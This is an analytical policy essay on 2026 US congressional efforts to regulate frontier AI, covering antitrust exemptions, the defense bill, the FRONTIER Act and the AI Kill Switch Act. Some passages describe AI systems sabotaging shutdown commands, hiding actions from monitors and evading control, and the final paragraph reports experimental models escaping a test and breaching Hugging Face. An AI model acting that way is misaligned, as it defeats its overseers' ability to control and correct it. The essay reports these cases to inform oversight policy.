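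The separate bill, Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would give companies firmer protection for a joint delay than Latta's amendment. The amendment exempts the exchange of information "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies", which leaves some doubt about whether the resulting agreement is exempt. The separate bill removes that doubt by also covering companies that "enter into agreements". Latta's amendment would deny the exemption whenever the attorney general or the FTC determined that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", and a hostile official could say that about almost any joint delay. Under the separate bill, once companies had proved good faith, the government could stop them only by showing that their actions would probably increase AI risks overall.

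The sponsors presented this as protection against China. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) emphasizes espionage and distillation, and its list of key provisions does not mention joint delays. Yet five of the six risks in Latta's amendment can arise without any foreign government involvement. A measure can therefore be publicized as a response to foreign threats while changing what American companies may do among themselves. The list of supporters was unusually broad, including Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

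Others feared that the largest companies would gain too much. By September lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms were questioning a limited antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. AI companies made a broader request that would have let them coordinate a slowdown of AI development. In October the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

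The Schiff-Banks bill guards against this by placing the burden of proof on companies and limiting how they use the information they receive. Just Security concludes that abuse would be "highly unlikely", which seems too confident, at least for joint delays. Companies would have to give notice of a delay but would not need permission. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so a small competitor might not learn why several large ones had postponed a product. The bill's explicit warning against price-fixing and boycotts applies only to the clause on sharing information, not to the one on delays, although a price-fixing deal would still fail the test of exclusive purpose.

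### What happened to the exemption

In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" the exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. "Secured" cannot mean that the Senate had passed it, because Democrats had blocked debate on the bill on 14 July. Banks had used the same word about AI OVERWATCH when it was only in the manager's amendment, so the exemption had probably reached a similar stage. The Schiff-Banks amendment itself was "ordered to lie on the table", the usual wording for an amendment that a senator has filed but the Senate has not taken up.

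On 4 December, it was still unclear whether negotiators would keep any part of the exemption in the final defense bill. Eastland names only the three chip bills as newly approved for the package, but the article is about chip sales and might not have mentioned an antitrust provision. The administration's remark in October is a worse sign, given what happened to GAIN after the White House opposed it, but the remark was about a broader request than Schiff and Banks had made.

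The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the model for the new proposal, is a narrower exemption with a clearer place in the bill. It protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Its sponsors also tried the defense bill first, but in June 2015 they got only 56 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to move toward adding it. The act became law that December as part of a large spending bill.

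Negotiators left an extension of the 2015 cyber sharing act out of the fiscal 2026 defense bill, MeriTalk reported, and the act now expires on 11 December 2026. Section 1706 of the House's fiscal 2027 bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In a letter dated 1 November, 35 business associations asked negotiators to keep the section, which would help companies warn each other about attacks that use AI. But Just Security argues that the 2015 act does not cover the wider risks that the Schiff-Banks bill addresses, such as losing control of a model.

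If Congress enacts both measures, they would allow companies to share a warning about a dangerous model or agree on a delay, but neither would require a developer to do anything about such a model.

### Duties on frontier developers in the fiscal 2027 amendments

The fiscal 2027 amendments include a good deal about AI, but no duty on private frontier developers has turned up among those whose contents are known from the sources here. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the floor amendments, includes four with an explicit AI component among those numbered up to 100:

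- Vern Buchanan, a Florida Republican, asked the Pentagon for a report on the threat that AI-powered attacks and fraud pose to military bases and personnel.
- Kat Cammack, also a Florida Republican, had one amendment to favor research partnerships with universities in fields including AI, and another to require a strategy for using AI across the military and the defense industry.
- André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, wanted the Pentagon to publish unclassified summaries of its reports on autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

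All four direct the Pentagon to do something, and none tells a developer to test a model before releasing it.

The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft included a section titled "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program". The program belongs to the Defense Department, although incident reporting is also a standard part of proposals for frontier AI oversight. Another section of the draft would create a framework for deploying AI models quickly.

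The Congressional Record lists 108 Senate amendments filed on 13 July. Banks cosponsored the antitrust exemption and also filed AI OVERWATCH that day, and neither would impose safety duties on developers. The list gives each amendment's number and sponsor but not its subject, so one of the others could contain such a duty. House members submitted many more amendments. Submission numbers in the Rules Committee's list run past 1,300, and E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reported that the committee blocked hundreds of amendments. A House member may have proposed a duty on developers that never reached the floor.

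The House adopted an amendment by Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, that would give contractors critical to military operations 72 hours to report Chinese-linked hardware or software that they discover in certain networks. It passed by voice vote in a large package. An AI developer could face this deadline, but only as a Pentagon contractor of this kind, and the same rule would apply to a shipping company.

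## Why frontier AI oversight has no equivalent must-pass bill

On 23 July 2026, the day after the House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill, House members introduced two bills to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Each would also let a cabinet secretary order a company to restrict a model in an emergency.

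The two oversight bills came too late to be House amendments to the defense bill. They could still have been added in December, when negotiators agreed to include three chip bills that were in neither chamber's passed version. But neither oversight bill was among those that, according to Eastland, congressional leaders had approved for the package.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is aimed at developers of very large models. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand H200 chips, each performing 2,000 trillion operations a second, would need about 58 days at full speed to do that many.

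The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. Raising it would make sense if training runs of this size became routine and the resulting models were harmless. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold. Commerce would have to consider such advances when reviewing the threshold, but could not lower it in response.

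A developer's duties would grow with its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years. Each group in the table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with Commerce and pass a yearly outside audit |
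| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by an organization that Commerce has licensed |

The assessors would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An assessor who finds the danger imminent must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

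Suppose that on 5 March the secretary serves a provisional order suspending a model. The developer has until 15 March to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 14 April. That leaves five days to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order lapses on 19 April, 45 days after it was served. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

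This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the administration instead imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and Commerce lifted the controls at the end of the month. The FRONTIER Act would bar Commerce from using export controls in this way if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of its reason.

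### The clause on state laws

The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office said the text was aimed at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and could protect minors. An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June as the Great American AI Act, would have overridden all state laws specifically regulating AI development, but only for three years. The July clause covers fewer subjects and has no end date.

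On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal law a minimum standard for states, rather than the maximum set by the July text. States could enforce laws that protect the public more than the federal one does, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. For example, if the federal law required one audit a year, a state could require two under the outline but not under the July text. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

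Overriding only weak state laws removes most of what the bill offered the industry, because a company that satisfies the strictest state will usually satisfy the weaker ones too. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that federal preemption would improve the government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

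### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a narrower bill. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

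Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out each order, which would have to be proportionate to the danger. Homeland Security could act if a system sabotaged a shutdown command, hid its actions from monitors, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in losses through unintended conduct. It might first tell the company to disable one capability or reduce the system's computing power. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

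Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also predicts that companies would only meet the government's minimum "as opposed to competing on safety". His objection about speed is strong for attacks that last minutes but much weaker for a model that stays in use for months after its faults are known. His objection about minimum standards applies to most safety regulation, and he would need to show that AI companies now compete on safety enough for losing that competition to matter.

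Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January. In November he said "it can be done in a lame duck session" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, which will give him some control over the agenda when they take the majority in January.

### How the oversight bills compare with the chip bills

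| Feature | Three chip bills | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to defense | Meant to keep advanced computing from China's military | Covers weapons and cyberattacks, but regulates commercial developers | Covers loss of control, including in critical infrastructure |
| Existing statute | AI OVERWATCH would amend ECRA | None; it would be a new law | None for these duties; new rules due within 90 days |
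| Existing agency | BIS already licenses chip exports | Commerce tests models by agreement, but would need a new office | Homeland Security has a cyber agency, which would need new powers |
| House committees | Foreign Affairs | Energy and Commerce; Science | Homeland Security |
| Committee approval | Versions of all three by July | No hearing by mid-September | Still in committee in late November |
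| Agreement between parties | House leaders of both parties support chip limits | Sponsors from both parties disagree about state laws | Sponsors from both parties; leaders' positions unclear |
| White House | Supplied language for one bill and comments on another | Wants a light national standard; position on the bill unclear | Position unclear |

The difference in defense content is smaller than it first appears, because the FRONTIER Act is partly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its sponsors could reasonably argue for including it in a defense bill, since the fiscal 2021 defense bill carried a company-ownership law with a much weaker military connection.

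The lack of an existing statute is a more serious handicap. Congress can stop a chip sale to China by telling BIS to refuse the license, but a company needs no permission to train a model in the United States. To oversee frontier AI, Congress would have to create the duty, the agency's powers, the penalties and the right of appeal, and members could dispute each of these. This is why the FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long. It borrows its definition of AI from the National AI Initiative Act, which was part of an earlier defense bill.

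The government already has some of the staff it would need. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with developers voluntarily, and the June draft would have given it funding and a basis in statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In June Trump also asked developers to submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Making a voluntary review compulsory is easier than starting from nothing, but Congress would still have to decide what happens when a model fails.

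Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page June draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, pressed for a markup in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 17 September, Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November.

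The House Foreign Affairs chairman could clear chip bills that his own committee had already approved, but the leaders of Energy and Commerce would have had to clear the FRONTIER Act before their members had debated or amended it.

The White House has become more open to federal oversight. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock dates a marked change in officials' statements to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the administration's March 2026 legislative framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with letting every state add stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would also limit the president's choice of legal tools. The Kill Switch Act would mainly add to the executive's powers, as ECRA did in 2018, so it might meet less resistance on that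 point.

The Kill Switch Act had not advanced by late November, even though it went to only one House committee, relies on an existing security agency and says comparatively little about ordinary business practices. Despite these advantages, it lacked the committee approval and clear support from party leaders that the chip bills had. However, it had been pending for only four months, a short time for any bill, while the chip sponsors had been revising their ideas since at least 2025.

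### Other bills that could carry oversight

The NDAA is not the only candidate. Each alternative has rules that make it suitable for some kinds of provision and unsuitable for others.

The rules against new legislation in appropriations bills still let Congress bar an agency from spending money on a particular activity. Congress could use such a limit to stop BIS from processing licenses for the most powerful chips, at least for a year. It could not use one to require a developer to test a model, because cutting off an agency's money creates no duty for a private company.

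The five-bill spending package that Congress passed in early 2026 fits this pattern. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists AI provisions that direct agencies, not developers. They call for a Treasury report on AI in sanctions and anti-money-laundering work, and for White House budget office guidance on preparing agencies' data.

Party leaders can get around the restriction by adding a whole bill to a large spending package and either waiving the rules or counting on no member to object. Congress passed the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law this way. A year-end spending package is therefore the most realistic alternative for frontier AI oversight.

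A reconciliation bill avoids the filibuster, but under the Byrd rule any senator can challenge a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy. Keeping such a provision takes 60 votes.

The FRONTIER Act's duties would almost certainly fail this test. Its fines of $1 million a day could raise revenue, but they are meant to make companies comply and would raise nothing if every company did. Sponsors could instead tax very large training runs and give a discount to developers that pass an audit. That would have a better chance under the rule, but a wealthy developer could pay the tax and skip the audit, and the bill could not give the secretary emergency power to stop a model. The president could also veto it.

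Senator Ted Cruz tried this kind of redesign for the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but it did not persuade senators to support the policy.

Congress also writes an annual intelligence authorization bill, which sets policy for the intelligence agencies, and it has often passed that bill inside the NDAA. Adding an outside provision to the intelligence bill is therefore usually another way to get it into the NDAA. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 NDAA included rules on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

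This bill would be particularly well suited to classified testing of advanced models. Trump's June order gave the National Security Agency a role in developing the tests, and the intelligence committees could write that role into law. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may become chairman of Senate Intelligence in January, also has a proposal for testing models. But his plan would put a Commerce Department institute in charge, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so the commerce committees could claim jurisdiction. They would have an even stronger claim over a rule requiring private companies to submit their models.

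When a law is about to expire, members of Congress can attach new legislation to the bill that renews it. Obernolte and Trahan tried this with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have extended the act through fiscal 2035. Objections to the Homeland Security Department's cyber agency had helped hold up a long-term renewal, and the same agency would issue orders under the Kill Switch Act. A bill combining the renewal with the Kill Switch Act could therefore attract the renewal's opponents as well as its supporters.

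Congress does not always act before a law expires. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorizes surveillance of foreigners abroad, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress repeatedly failed to agree on it. Intelligence agencies expected to continue under existing approvals until March 2027, which made missing the deadline less serious. Negotiators also left two expiring cyber programs and a technology fund out of the fiscal 2026 defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. Congress can usually delay a decision by passing a short extension, which does not have to include other legislation.

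Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI developers, so it has none to renew. If it passed one with an end date, it would have a regular occasion to change the rules, but it could also let them lapse.

### Whether the vehicle or the agreement is missing

Frontier AI oversight is harder to pass because it has no natural legislative vehicle. But the main obstacle may be that members disagree about what the law should require, and their leaders would find a vehicle if they agreed. If the missing vehicle were the main problem, there should be a finished bill with wide support and no must-pass bill to attach it to. Measures should fail even when a vehicle is available if the main problem is disagreement.

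The evidence from late 2026 mostly fits the explanation that lawmakers disagreed about what to pass. In November the defense bill was still open to new text, but Lau and colleagues noted that Trahan and Obernolte had not agreed on a version of the FRONTIER Act to add to it.

The attempt to override state AI laws is the clearest case of a measure that had a must-pass bill available but lacked the agreement needed to be included. Negotiators left it out of the fiscal 2026 defense bill despite White House support. The measure would have reduced regulation, so its failure does not prove that an oversight bill would fail too. But the FRONTIER Act's possible supporters are also divided over how much power states should keep.

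There is much more agreement on the federal duties themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption would make it harmful overall. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

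Redrafting has already changed some critics' views. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, and praised its narrower preemption. The November outline could win over more critics, including Lieu, who has said he would reject a federal ceiling, but it could also lose Obernolte, who presented the original as a uniform national standard. Changes to the preemption clause that gain supporters on one side tend to lose them on the other, and attaching the bill to must-pass legislation would not solve that problem.

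Public support for regulating AI does not settle which law Congress should pass. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who hold that view can still want different laws, and proposals from members of Congress range from voluntary reporting of flaws to a ban on superintelligence.

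Some bills with enough agreement to get through committee have still had to wait, which is some evidence on the other side. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". However, the House was away for much of that period, and most of the bills dealt with easier subjects, such as research.

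A must-pass bill can also reduce how much agreement a measure needs. On its own, an oversight bill would need floor time in both chambers, usually 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature. As a rider, it would need leaders willing to include it and few members willing to defeat the whole package over it. The chip bills, which might well have failed as separate bills, got into the 2026 negotiations despite opposition from the tech industry and without a White House endorsement.

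The defense bill's annual deadline also encourages compromise. GAIN's sponsors, for example, narrowed their bill while negotiators were deciding what to keep. Members have less reason to make painful concessions on a bill with no expected vote date. The lack of a must-pass bill may therefore be one cause of the lack of agreement, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

Still, disagreement was the more immediate obstacle in December 2026. Sponsors had to agree on a text before they could use any opening in the defense bill. A better test would be a bill that Energy and Commerce approved, Obernolte and Trahan both supported, party leaders endorsed and the White House did not oppose. If that bill then missed both the next defense bill and the next spending package, the vehicle would look like the real problem. Congress could also run a smaller test by attaching incident reporting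 alone, without a clause on state laws. If that passed, it would suggest that agreement on the reporting duty had been enough. A failure would be harder to interpret, since companies might oppose any new duty that came without relief from state rules.

### The case for passing oversight on its own

Some people would not want to attach frontier AI oversight to a must-pass bill even if one were available. The FRONTIER Act would let an official halt a company's main product, set criminal penalties and decide which state safety laws survive. Supporters of a separate vote argue that measures this important to a domestic industry deserve hearings, amendments and a recorded decision. Voters could then tell who supported them, because a vote on a trillion-dollar defense bill reveals almost nothing about a member's view of AI audits.

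Obernolte's plan is close to this approach. In September he hoped to combine the package's pieces into a single AI bill for a House vote in December. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants the full Senate to act faster on bills with broad bipartisan support in committee, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Faster action would make separate passage more practical, at least for measures both parties support.

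The usual argument against insisting on a separate vote is that very few bills become law on their own, so the result may be no law at all. Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" but supported it because he wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Passing a separate bill will still be difficult after the Democratic majorities arrive in January. With 56 senators, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto.

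The case for public committee work is stronger than the case for a separate final vote. An oversight bill could go through committee before its sponsors sought a place in the defense bill, as AI OVERWATCH did. The Kill Switch Act shows why that stage matters. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, which involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. A committee could quickly fix that gap, but members voting on a finished defense package could not amend the text.
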